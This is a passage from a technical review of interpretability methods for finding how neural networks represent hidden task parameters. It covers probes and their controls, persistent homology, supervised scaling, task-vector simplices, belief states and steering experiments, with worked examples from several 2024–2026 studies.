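For a value in the middle of the switched-on-units code, two other states lie within a distance of 1 and eight lie within a distance of 2. Doubling the distance quadruples the count, so the estimated dimension is log 4 / log 2 = 2, although the code has only one parameter. The path folds so sharply that the number of nearby states grows with distance as fast as it would on a sheet. If the parameter were continuous and each unit rose gradually, a small enough radius would give the correct answer of 1. But a radius smaller than the noise would give an estimate closer to the number of noisy dimensions, so an estimate means little without the range of distances over which it holds.

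Estimators of this kind also count everything that varies. When a network follows a circular path, its hidden states vary with the path's radius, but also with the current angle and step size. Task vectors avoid much of this extra variation, but an experiment yields perhaps a few dozen of them, too few to count neighbours reliably.

Persistent homology can detect loops, which a circular parameter should produce. The method joins all pairs of points closer than some threshold, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present, and records which loops appear and disappear as the threshold grows. With 24 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a loop appears at a threshold of 0.26, when neighbours connect, and lasts until 1.73, when triangles first cover the centre. Researchers take a loop that lasts over a wide range of thresholds as evidence of a ring.

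An arc that nearly closes also forms a loop. If it covers 300 of the 360 degrees, the gap is 1 unit wide, so a loop appears once the threshold reaches 1 and lasts until about 1.73. That is roughly half as long as for the full circle, and deciding whether a loop lasts long enough to count is a matter of judgement. The switched-on units never produce a loop at any threshold, so on this code persistent homology avoids the mistake one could make from the PCA plot. But it has to be run on the full hidden states, because in a plot of the second component against the third, the same path crosses itself and encloses a region that does not exist in the original space. Even a correct loop doesn't show that the states between the measured points are meaningful, a doubt that *Spokes, not a Ring* raises about the days of the week.

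### Linear and nonlinear probes

Probes need labels, and in return they test for a named quantity. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than the mean scores 0. A high linear R² on fresh data establishes that some weighted sum of the activations tracks the quantity. Researchers often fit a small neural network to the same states as well, and compare the scores:

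ΔR² = R²(nonlinear) − R²(linear).

*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) measures this difference, which it calls the probing gap, in a model that compresses a highway manoeuvre into ten numbers and reconstructs it from them. For a vehicle's starting lateral position, a linear probe on those numbers reached an R² of 0.952 and a nonlinear probe 0.989, a gap of under 0.04. For the duration of the manoeuvre's last phase, the scores were 0.111 and 0.658, a gap of about 0.55. The ten numbers evidently carry information about that duration, but no single direction tracks it well.

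The gap depends on how the states relate to the label a researcher has chosen, so its size does not show whether the code is curved or straight. The gap is zero for the parabola and the switched-on units, neither of which is straight, because a linear probe recovers the value perfectly from both. Suppose a network stores a heading θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). A linear probe for θ itself, measured from −180 to 180 degrees, reaches an R² of only 0.61, while linear probes for cos θ and sin θ are perfect. Mammen and colleagues interpret their results similarly. Their timing labels come from a model that divides each manoeuvre into three phases, and they suggest that the network encodes the continuous motion rather than those divisions.

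A nonlinear probe may also compute the quantity on its own. On Hong and colleagues' circles, for example, it could work out the radius from a single raw point, without the transformer. Linear probes have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A probe's R² therefore means little until researchers know what the same probe would score on other inputs, such as the raw points.

### Controls for probes

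The simplest control is to shuffle the labels. A linear probe on 128 activations has 128 weights to adjust, so when fitted to 200 sequences it will reach an average R² of about 0.64 on those sequences even if the labels are random. On new sequences, the score falls to zero or below. Mammen and colleagues used a related check, fitting their probes to random vectors, and all the scores were between −0.016 and 0.

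Shuffling labels across sequences detects overfitting, but it doesn't test whether the network arranges values by size. Suppose researchers instead give every sequence with value 3 the label 17, every sequence with value 4 the label 9, and likewise reassign the other values. A linear probe on the switched-on units still scores perfectly, because weights on 24 units can produce any list of 24 numbers. Success with the correct labels therefore shows only that the states for different values are distinct.

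Leaving values out when fitting a probe tests how the values are arranged, and values at the end of the range are more informative than ones scattered through the middle. If a probe on the switched-on units is fitted without value 12, the solution with the smallest weights still predicts 12 correctly, since it predicts the midpoint between 11 and 13. But if the probe is fitted only on values 1 to 18, units 19 to 24 are never on, so it learns no weights for them and outputs 18 for all six remaining values. A straight code would pass this test, as would the parabola. The held-out values must also be new to the probe, whereas the unfamiliar radii in Hong and colleagues' plots were new only to the network.

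Comparisons with an untrained network and with the raw input would help as much with probes as with Hong and colleagues' PCA plots. As a control, Mammen and colleagues instead probe a PCA compression of the raw data, which has as many dimensions as the model's code but involves no learning beyond PCA.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) shows why these two controls matter for continuous quantities. In its simulated world, Rayworld, two discs move through a plane at constant velocity. At each of 40 time steps, a transformer with about 25 million weights receives a single row of 128 pixels, the view of an observer at a fixed point, and learns to predict the next row. It never receives the discs' positions or velocities. Brodjian and colleagues tried to recover these eight numbers with linear and nonlinear probes. The four velocity components are latent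 task parameters in the strict sense because they stay fixed within a sequence, while the positions change from frame to frame.

| Input to the probe | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | 0.305 | 0.885 | 0.580 |
| Untrained network | 0.738 | 0.945 | 0.207 |
| Trained network | 0.872 | 0.973 | 0.101 |

The nonlinear probe does almost as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, and not much worse on the raw frames, so the last row alone doesn't show that the transformer learned to track the discs in a nearly linear form. The linear score rises from 0.305 on the raw frames to 0.738 on the untrained network, probably because random layers turn the pixels into many nonlinear features that a linear probe can combine. Training adds 0.134 to the linear score and 0.028 to the nonlinear one. Training matters more in a version where discs vanish for up to 12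 frames and the network must carry their positions forward, raising the linear score from 0.608 to 0.907.

Brodjian and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information the probes found. They moved one disc in the simulator, changed the hidden state until the probe's output matched the new position, and compared the network's next frame with the true one. On their scale, −1 means the frame matches the old position and +1 means it matches the new one. Edits along the linear probe scored −0.10 and edits along the nonlinear probe scored −0.16, both failures. After the linear edits, the probe's output matched the new position exactly, but the network's next frame did not show the disc there.

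The hidden state could still represent a moved disc. Brodjian and colleagues trained a separate network to map simulator states to hidden states, and when they overwrote the hidden state with its output, the score rose to +0.59. At the layer where it worked best, this map accounted for only 34 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, and they conclude that much of the rest matters little to the prediction. PCA ranks directions by variance, so its leading components may not be the ones a network relies on.

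Their explanation is that the network predicts the next frame without ever forming a map of the discs. It seems to shift the recent frames and gradually refine them into the next one, so the discs' positions can be recovered even though the network doesn't use them in its computation. As evidence, they trained a network to predict frames from a viewpoint it did not know in advance, which forced it to keep a state that would work for any viewpoint. In the version with 8 pixels per frame, editing along the linear probe improved from +0.21 to +0.55.

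Results from the board game Othello also show, even more clearly, that a high probe score does not mean the network uses what the probe recovers. In a variant where pieces never change colour, linear probes recovered the board perfectly from the trained network, the untrained network and the list of moves. Edits along the probe scored −0.95, which means they had almost no effect. Under the standard rules, the linear probe scored slightly lower, at 0.975, but this was well above the untrained network's 0.577, and edits along the probe scored +0.82. In these two games, the improvement over the untrained network was a better guide than the probe's score to whether the network used the board. But Rayworld's linear probe also improved with training, and steering along it failed, so comparison with an untrained network cannot replace an intervention.

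### Comparing several candidate shapes

The viewer of a PCA plot has to judge whether the points look like a line, an arc or a ring. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, replace that judgement with a comparison of scores. A researcher proposes a shape and calculates how far apart each pair of labels would be on it. For example, if dates lie on a circle and y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, two dates whose y values differ by δ should be 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) apart. The method then finds the linear projection W of the hidden states, here into three dimensions, whose distances best match these targets.

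The score comes from states that played no part in fitting W. With dᵢⱼ as the target distance between held-out states xᵢ and xⱼ, the stress is

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²,

where both sums run over all pairs. A stress of 0 is a perfect match. Repeating the procedure for each candidate gives a ranking, and Tiblias and colleagues used seven: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a circle with discrete steps, and a set of clusters at equal distances from one another.

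They applied the method to language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, most with two or three billion parameters and the largest with 70 billion. Each prompt described three people doing something at different times, then asked a question such as who did it first. Dates fitted a circle best in nearly every model. Durations, from one day to four years, fitted a logarithmic line, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years. The best shape also depended on the question. When the prompt gave dates but asked who was born in spring, the states at the end of the prompt fitted clusters instead of a circle.

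Shuffled labels gave much worse scores. In one test, the label combined a duration with a starting day, and the candidate shape was a flat sheet. Llama's score, −log S, where S is the stress, was 2.17 with the true labels and 0.47 with shuffled ones. If the logarithm is natural, the stresses were 0.11 and 0.63. This is good evidence that the method doesn't find a requested shape in arbitrary data.

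Choosing between reasonable shapes is much harder because their scores are often close. For cities, Llama scored 2.29 with distances measured straight through a globe and 2.12 with distances along its surface. To separate near ties, Tiblias and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation five times, then resampled the data 500 times, until one candidate's lead was statistically significant. Repeating the measurements makes a difference more certain, but the difference may still be small. The winner is also only the best of the shapes tested. For durations, the labels themselves were spaced logarithmically, so Tiblias and colleagues leave open whether the compression comes from the models or the dataset.

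They suggest that ties may arise because models hold several valid representations at once. The switched-on units suggest a simpler possible explanation, because a linear projection can send those 24 states to any 24 positions if each unit's weights equal the step from one target position to the next. The same code would therefore fit a line, a logarithmic line, a semicircle and a circle with zero stress. Leaving out scattered values would hardly help to distinguish these shapes, because the projection places each missing value between its neighbours, which is roughly right for any smooth shape. Leaving out a long stretch of neighbouring values would work better. Real hidden states are unlikely to be this flexible, but a code that bends through many dimensions will be compatible with more than one shape.

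Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the subspaces the method found. At the first layer, noise in as few as two of these dimensions lowered the accuracy of Llama's answers, whereas the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The subspaces evidently carry information that the model uses, but noise would disrupt a line or a cluster as readily as a circle, so this result is not evidence for one shape over another.

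The table lists what a positive result from each test supports and the most important way it can mislead.

| Test | Claim supported | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, share of variance | states lie near a flat subspace of a given dimension | hides small bends, and draws an arch from ordered states that keep turning |
| Linear probe | a weighted sum of activations tracks the quantity | succeeds on curved codes, and on information the network doesn't use |
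| Probing gap ΔR² | the chosen label is not a linear function of the states | depends on the label, and the nonlinear probe may compute the quantity itself |
| Path length against straight-line distance | the curve bends | noise lengthens the path, and uneven spacing goes unnoticed |
| Intrinsic-dimension estimate | number of ways the states vary locally | changes with scale, and counts every source of variation |
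| Persistent homology | the states form a closed loop | a nearly closed arc also gives a loop |
| Supervised multidimensional scaling | one candidate shape fits better than the others | near ties, and the true shape may not be on the list |

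## A finite set of training tasks: mixtures of task vectors

Researchers who test for lines and curves know the parameter value behind each hidden state, but the network has to infer it from the sequence. Partway through, it often has too little evidence to identify a single value. If it was trained on only a few values, it could represent this uncertainty as a weighted average of their task vectors.

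### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. After four heads and one tail, the likelihoods are 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.07203 for the 0.7 coin and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.00567 for the 0.3 coin. The posterior for the 0.7 coin is therefore

0.07203 / (0.07203 + 0.00567) = 0.927,

and the best estimate of the chance of another head is 0.927 × 0.7 + 0.073 × 0.3 = 0.671.

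Optimal prediction needs the weights on both coins, not just which coin is likelier. A predictor that committed to the likelier coin would predict 0.7, which is close when the posterior strongly favors that coin. But after a single head the posterior is only 0.7, and the correct prediction is 0.58.

The prediction also depends on which coins were possible. Someone with a uniform prior over all coins predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, which here is 5/7, or 0.714. The two predictions differ more when the coin is outside the original pair. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the two-coin predictor still gives heads a probability of 0.7, while the uniform prior gives 0.892.

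A network could store the two-coin posterior by giving each coin a task vector and holding the state 0.073 θ₀.₃ + 0.927 θ₀.₇, which lies 93 per cent of the way from θ₀.₃ to θ₀.₇. With three tasks, the state lies in a triangle with the task vectors at its corners. With K tasks, the shape is a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to K corners and K − 1 dimensions. Each corner represents certainty about one task, and the centre represents complete uncertainty.

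### Task vectors as corners

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested whether small transformers store posteriors in this way. They trained networks from scratch on three kinds of sequence:

- rolls of a six-sided die with hidden face probabilities
- linear regression, where each sequence lists inputs x with six coordinates and outputs y = w·x plus noise, for a hidden weight vector w
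- Markov chains over six symbols, where a hidden table gives the probabilities of the next symbol after each current one.

In the main tests, each network trained on only three dice, three weight vectors or three tables. The dice and Markov networks had six layers, the regression network had sixteen, and all had hidden states of 128 numbers.

Yan and colleagues define the task vector for task k as a limit,

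θₖ = lim (t → ∞) ( E[hₜ | z = k] − μₜ ),

where hₜ is the hidden state at position t and μₜ is its mean over all tasks. The limit matters because early in a sequence the posterior still gives weight to the other tasks. An average taken there would fall inside the simplex instead of at a corner. In practice they averaged over a window of late positions, where the posterior had almost settled.

They then list four properties that the hidden states should have. Here νₛ is a vector that depends only on the current token s.

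| Property | Claim |
|---|---|
| P0, stability | after a long context, the task and the current token determine the hidden state |
| P1, additivity | their contributions add up: hₜ ≈ μₜ + θ_z + νₛ |
| P2, interpolation | at any point, hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σ βₖθₖ + νₛ, with weights βₖ that are never negative and sum to 1 |
| P3, posterior alignment | the weights βₖ are the posterior probabilities of the tasks |

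Stability held in all three networks. At the end of the sequence, the task and the current token together explained at least 97.5 per cent of the variance in every layer of the dice network, 92.9 per cent in every layer of the Markov network and 91.6 per cent in the layers reported for regression.

Additivity was less uniform. Yan and colleagues measured it by calculating how much of the explained variance came from particular combinations of task and token. This interaction never exceeded 1.3 per cent for dice, but it reached 51 per cent in the last layer of the Markov network, as one would expect if late layers encode the prediction itself. The next roll of a die doesn't depend on the current one, but the next symbol of a Markov chain depends on the hidden table and the current symbol together, so a state that contains the prediction can't be a sum of separate task and token parts. When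 they added the network's output as an explanatory variable, it accounted for nearly all of the interaction. The simplex therefore describes the middle layers.

There, the weights tracked the posterior closely. In a middle layer of the Markov network, the task with the largest weight also had the largest posterior probability at essentially every held-out position, and the weights accounted for 98 per cent of the posterior's variance. With random vectors of the same length, the top tasks matched at only 72 per cent of positions, and the weights accounted for only 16 per cent of the variance.

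PCA followed by clustering recovered the same corners without task labels, provided the effect of the current token was removed first. Without that step the method did worse, and on a network trained with 64 additional tasks, the task with the largest resulting weight matched the most likely task under the posterior only 51 per cent of the time. The current token caused about as much variation as the task did, so the leading components mixed the two.

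Yan and colleagues also prove that two further transformer blocks could turn such a state into the Bayesian prediction. The first block looks up what each task predicts after the current token and averages these predictions using the posterior weights, which takes 18 hidden units for three tasks and six symbols. The second converts the result into the form the output layer needs. The proof leaves out layer normalization, and it doesn't establish that the trained networks work this way.

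### Changing the mixture

Yan and colleagues tested whether the networks use the weights by replacing them. At a middle layer, they removed the part of the hidden state in the plane of the three task vectors and inserted a mixture of those vectors with random weights. They then compared the output with the correct prediction for that mixture, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For regression, they used the root-mean-square error instead.

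| Experiment | Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Regression | error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The regression result is weaker than the other two. With weights drawn this way, outputs typically have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so an error of 1.1 is still considerable.

The Markov result is also less decisive than the drop from 0.23 suggests, because the unsteered network had no information about the random target. Steering towards the most likely task alone is a harder comparison, and it gave 0.092, against 0.062 for the full mixture. The network responds to the weights, but most of the improvement comes from steering towards the most likely task. Using the same plane with the corners relabelled gave 0.143 when two were swapped and 0.198 when all three were wrong, so the positions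 of the individual corners matter too.

The steering results don't show whether a point inside the triangle represents uncertainty among three tasks or a single intermediate task. If we mix three dice according to the posterior, the resulting face probabilities are also those of a single intermediate die. Likewise, an average of Markov tables is a Markov table, and an average of the predictions w·x is the prediction of the averaged weight vector. A network would therefore pass the same test in either case. With only three randomly chosen dice, the posterior and the averaged face probabilities determine each other, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

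They come apart when there are more tasks. Suppose there are three coins, with heads probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Certainty about the 0.5 coin and an even split between the other two both predict heads with probability 0.5. After one more head, however, the first posterior still gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.58. The average probability alone is not enough to make this update. (A transformer can reread the earlier tosses, so it isn't strictly forced to keep the full posterior in its latest hidden state.)

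### Belief states

Work on belief-state geometry bears on whether networks keep the full posterior anyway. It began with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), in which Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied hidden Markov models, generators that move between hidden states as they emit symbols. An ideal observer can't see the current state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. Together, these probabilities form a belief state. For a generator with three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one such generator, called Mess3, the reachable points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map could recover these belief states from a transformer's activations.

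A latent task with finitely many values is the special case where the generator never leaves its starting state. The two coins, for example, are a generator with two hidden states and no transitions between them. In a 2026 blog post, Ray, Riechers and Shai combine this case with the earlier one. Each of their sequences comes from one of two Mess3 generators with different settings. The predictor has to infer which generator is running, which is fixed for the whole sequence, and the generator's current state, which can change at each step.

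The ideal belief is the list (w₁b₁, w₂b₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the posterior probabilities of the two generators, and b₁ and b₂ are the beliefs about the hidden state within each. If w₁ is 0.8 and b₁ is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first three entries are (0.40, 0.24, 0.16). As evidence against the first generator accumulates, w₁ falls and that generator's triangle of possible beliefs shrinks towards zero, while the other triangle grows. Plotted over all contexts, each generator's weighted beliefs fill a cone.

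Ray and colleagues trained transformers on this mixture and fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the exact beliefs. The map's R² on new sequences was about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The belief has five dimensions because it consists of six probabilities that sum to 1. The distribution over the three possible next symbols has only two. So the trained network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction, which supports treating interior points as posteriors rather than averaged predictions.

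All of this evidence comes from a linear probe, and Ray and colleagues report no steering experiments in the post. They also note that the geometry is cleanest when the initial weights are small, so the shape may depend on the initial weights as well as on the data.

In this code the task weight multiplies the belief about the current state, whereas in the middle layers of the dice and Markov networks the task and the token contribute separately. This is probably because the current state is hidden, but Yan and colleagues' networks receive the current token directly, so the task doesn't affect what they should believe about it.

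### Tasks outside the training set

If the known coins land heads with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, no mixture of those tasks can describe a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. To find out how a network might go beyond its training tasks, Yan and colleagues changed the training data so that three major tasks supplied 90 per cent of the sequences and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10 per cent. They then tested the networks on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

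They compared each network with two ideal predictors. One, which they call Bayesian task retrieval, computes the posterior over the training tasks only, like the two-coin predictor. The other, which they call extrapolative task learning, uses a prior over all possible tasks, like the predictor that answers 5/7. For dice, the extrapolative predictor assigns probability (nₐ + 1)/(t + 6) to face a, which has appeared nₐ times in t rolls.

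The networks were closer to retrieval with few minor tasks and closer to extrapolation with many. In the Markov experiment, the switch came at about 150 minor tasks. Wider networks switched at a higher number of minor tasks, about 390 with hidden states of 512 numbers compared with about 30 with hidden states of 32.

The number of tasks was not the main cause, however. Adding minor tasks also left less data for each, because they always shared a tenth of the sequences. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per minor task constant, the network still favoured retrieval at 256 minor tasks, but by a smaller margin. They couldn't extend this comparison to 1,024 minor tasks, which would have needed more than all of the training data.

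Extrapolation also needs more dimensions than the major tasks provide. The face probabilities of a die have five degrees of freedom, but three task vectors span only a plane. Yan and colleagues prove that if there are many more degrees of freedom than the task vectors span, and small changes in the hidden state produce only small changes in the prediction, then accurate predictions require hidden states outside the task-vector subspace. The theorem doesn't determine in which direction these states leave the subspace.

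In the trained networks, the average hidden states for unseen tasks became nearly orthogonal to the plane of the major tasks. This is weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated low-dimensional subspaces are almost orthogonal anyway in 128 dimensions. Yan and colleagues therefore ran an unrestricted search for the two directions that mattered most to predictions on unseen Markov chains. They measured the overlap with the task plane on a scale from 0 to 1, where random directions average 0.016. The overlap was 0.08 to 0.14 early in training and fell to about the random level by the end, so the network learned to remove an initial overlap but did not make the directions more orthogonal than chance would.

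They also intervened on each subspace. The table gives the resulting increase in loss as a percentage of the improvement that context normally provides, so 100 means the intervention cancelled all of that improvement.

| Experiment | Task plane suppressed: major tasks | Task plane suppressed: unseen tasks | Other subspace suppressed: major tasks | Other subspace suppressed: unseen tasks | Random directions suppressed |
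|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 | 2.9 |
| Markov chains | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 | 3.0 |
| Regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 1.9 |

This is a double dissociation, in which damaging one part harms the first ability and spares the second, and damaging the other part does the reverse. Yan and colleagues subtracted between 1.5 and 2.5 times the component they were suppressing. Subtracting twice the component reverses it, which gives the network misleading information and helps to explain losses above 100 per cent. They found the second subspace by looking for directions that harmed predictions on minor tasks, which resemble unseen ones, so harm to unseen tasks was expected. It is more informative that the major tasks hardly suffered, because no data from them guided the search. The appendix gives different values for some of the same layers, such as 130 to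 175 per cent for regression where the main table has 85.4, but the contrast remains. It also held for dice and Markov chains when Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds.

The second subspace carries running statistics of the sequence. In the last layer of the dice network, the observed frequencies of the six faces accounted for up to 88 per cent of the subspace's variance. In the last layer of the Markov network, the frequencies of the symbols that had followed the current one accounted for about 75 per cent. In regression, the subspace tracked the predicted output w·x but not the estimated weights w. Yan and colleagues had limited it to two dimensions, too few for six weights, so the network could still store the weights elsewhere.

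The separation isn't complete either. The statistics of an unseen Markov chain predicted about half of the variance in its position within the task plane, so the state also encodes which major tasks the new one resembles. In the early layers, the directions a linear probe used to read these statistics covered most of the task plane, but the directions that most affected the prediction overlapped with it much less. As with Brodjian and colleagues' moving discs, the probe showed where the information was readable but not which part the network relied on.

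### When no task vector forms

The definition of a task vector assumes that hidden states settle once the task is clear. Yan and colleagues constructed a case where they don't. The hidden task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, such as (()()) but longer, whose characters appear in order at random places among meaningless tokens. To predict the next bracket, the network needs information about which part of the string has already appeared.

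At positions where a bracket had to match one much earlier, the task and the last three brackets left nearly all of the variance unexplained. Knowing how many brackets were still open left 58 to 84 per cent unexplained, while knowing the entire sequence of brackets so far left only about 3 per cent. The network encodes the history in detail, so its states for a task no longer cluster around their average.

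For Markov chains that depend on up to ten previous symbols, the hidden states were again mostly predictable once the analysis included that many symbols. Hong and colleagues' circular paths plausibly belong with these chains, since a few recent points give the angle, direction and step size. But Hong and colleagues averaged over everything except the radius, which discards the recent points that this analysis would include.

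### Pretrained models and the timing of task representations

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as giving an antonym or a French translation, and expressed each hidden state as a mixture of five task vectors. After one example, the correct task had the largest weight about as often as expected by chance. After four examples, it had the largest weight at least 97 per cent of the time. After 20, it always did, and its weight averaged about 0.95.

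In 11 of the models, hidden states from prompts for artificial tasks, such as writing a word twice, lay mostly outside the subspace of the familiar tasks. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, where even hidden states from ordinary prose overlapped strongly with that subspace. A familiar task left out when computing the subspace would be a useful control, because its hidden states might also lie outside.

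These results are observational, and a correct weight doesn't mean a model can do the task. Meta-Llama-3-8B's median accuracy on the first token of the answer was only 8 per cent across the 12 word tasks, yet its weights identified the task perfectly.

Yan and colleagues also tested personas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first-person statements typical of a character and measured the weight on that character's vector among three character vectors. The weight rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. When prompts mixed 32 statements from two characters, the weight on one character's vector rose almost linearly with that character's share of the statements (correlation 0.985).

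Yan and colleagues present this gradation as evidence of graded belief, but a posterior over which single character wrote all the statements would normally behave differently. With the two coins, 24 heads and 8 tails favour the 0.7 coin by more than 700,000 to 1, so the posterior is practically certain even though only three quarters of the tosses are heads. A weight that follows the proportion looks more like a record of the mix of statements. The smooth rise towards a corner in the unmixed prompts therefore isn't enough to identify a Bayesian posterior, and Yan and colleagues call the persona evidence qualitative.

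The results also depend on the position at which researchers read the hidden state. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared two kinds of task information in Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear decoders to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained, and copied hidden states into prompts without examples, as Hendel and colleagues had done, to test whether the model would then perform the task.

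The decoders could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt, but states that made the model perform the task when copied appeared mainly at the colon just before an answer. Most other formatting tokens did not reliably produce such states. On 12 of the tasks, states taken after more examples worked better, as expected if they accumulate evidence. On the other two, which involved counting colours or fruits in a list of three, copied states recovered less than half of the model's normal accuracy even after 32 examples. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3 models.

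So a state can identify the task at a position where it can't yet make the model perform it. The small networks trained on dice or circles may differ, because they have to predict the next item at every position. A language model given question-and-answer prompts needs the task mainly when it has to answer. Experiments that look for a curve of task vectors in language models should at least compare several positions and test by intervention which of them affect the answer.

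### A mixture of values and an intermediate value

If the training tasks are values of a continuous parameter, such as a radius, a point between two task vectors could represent uncertainty between the two values, if the representation is a simplex, or an intermediate value, if it is a smooth curve or line.

Hong and colleagues' experiment with offsets can distinguish these codes. When two task vectors were blended, the network usually added the intermediate offset. If the blend had represented uncertainty, the network should have favoured one of the two original offsets, so its line is not the edge of a posterior simplex. The network would rarely need to mix offsets anyway, since a single pair determines k.

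Their steering of the radius can't distinguish the two codes in the same way. If the network learned by minimizing squared error, as networks that output a single point usually do, its best prediction under uncertainty is an average. An even split between radii 1 and 4 then gives a predicted radius of 2.5, the same as certainty that the radius is 2.5. Similarly, for coins, a state halfway between those for heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 predicts heads with probability 0.5 under either code. The codes differ only in their predictions for more than one flip, since the chance of two heads in a row is 0.29 for the mixture and 0.25 for a fair coin.

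The arrangement of the task vectors doesn't always show whether they are corners of a simplex or samples from a curve. Two vectors define a segment and three usually define a triangle in either case. Sixteen equidistant corners would be easy to recognize, because PCA would give 15 components with 6.7 per cent of the variance each, whereas two components held 97 per cent for Hong and colleagues' 16 radii. But the corners need not be equidistant. Similar radii may well have similar task vectors, and the network could still mix them when uncertain.

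A curved code can represent both a value and the uncertainty about it. On the parabola (r, r²), an even mixture of the states for radii 1 and 4 lies 2.25 above the curve. This height is the mean of r² minus the square of the mean of r, which is the variance of a posterior split evenly between the two radii. Points on the curve then represent definite values, and points above it represent uncertainty. On a straight code, the same mixture coincides with the state for radius 2.5, so uncertainty between 1 and 4 can't be distinguished from a definite value of 2.5.

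The clearest test uses values absent from training. Suppose a network has trained only on the 0.3 and 0.7 coins and receives long sequences from coins in between. If it retrieves known tasks, its state should end up near one corner for most coins below 0.5 and near the other for most coins above. If it estimates the probability itself, its state should move gradually as the coin changes. We can't predict which will happen from the number of training values alone. In Yan and colleagues' Markov experiment, 256 minor tasks led to retrieval when they made up 40 per cent of the training sequences and to extrapolation when they made up 10 per cent.

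## Means, frequencies and line widths inferred from context

When a network has only a few tasks to choose from, it can represent the current task with weights on those tasks. Many hidden quantities can take any value in a range, such as the mean of a list of measurements, the frequency of an oscillation or the width of a column of text. Networks can infer all three from context, but the representations differ in shape.

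### The mean of a list of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, published in February 2026, Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of comma-separated numbers. They drew the numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and rounded them to whole numbers between 0 and 999. Llama has a separate token for each of these numbers, so its output at every comma is a full probability distribution over the next number. That distribution starts nearly uniform and closely matches the true one after about 100 numbers. By then it is smoother than a histogram of the numbers, which suggests that the model's predictions are biased toward a bell curve.

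The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 with σ fixed at 100, then varied σ from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In PCA plots of a late layer, the hidden states follow two smooth curves, one for the mean and one for σ. Other Llama models and models from the LFM and OLMo families gave similar plots. The plots don't establish how many dimensions the curves need, because PCA can make a path that curves through many dimensions look like a simple arch, but the path is curved in either case.

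### Linear field probes

While an ordinary linear probe returns a single estimate of the mean, a linear field probe returns a score for every possible mean. It has a separate weight vector w(μ) for each value of μ, which must change smoothly with μ, and the score for that value is w(μ)·h. Yocum, Allen and colleagues introduced the method in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* for features that are functions, such as a belief that gives a probability to every possible value. They prove that the arrangement of the weight vectors determines which functions the probe can read out. For example, if all the weight vectors lie in a plane, every readout is a weighted sum of the same two curves, so the probe can't produce a narrow peak at each of many values.

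Sarfati and colleagues trained such a probe at every layer to tell the nine means apart. It classified 87 per cent of held-out states correctly at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Weight vectors for nearby means pointed in similar directions, and the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between the means grew. The researchers could also estimate the vector for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400.

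A probe trained only to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked progressively less well on 350 versus 400, 400 versus 450, and so on. This is expected if the path curves. On a quarter circle, for example, a step at one end is perpendicular to a step at the other, so a probe that detects the first would not detect the second.

A straight path can also produce this drop. A probe that separates means of 300 and 350 has its threshold near 325, so it puts 600 and 650 on the same side even if the path is straight. The test can detect a bend only if the threshold is reset for each new pair. Weight vectors that turn smoothly are also weak evidence of a bend. For states on a straight line with equal noise, the ideal score for each candidate value μ includes one term proportional to μ and another proportional to μ². Sarfati and colleagues' probes have no added constant, so they must get the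 second term from a different direction in activation space. The weight vectors would then trace a parabola even though the states lie on a line. Sarfati and colleagues warn that the geometry of the probes differs from that of the states.

### Steering the mean

The interventions are better evidence that the bend matters. To move the model's belief about the mean from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues took the difference between the average last-layer states for 700 and 300, and added half of it to the states for 300. By the time the output's mean reached 500, the distribution had become much too wide and lost its normal shape. When they instead moved the states along a smooth curve fitted through the average states for all nine means, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

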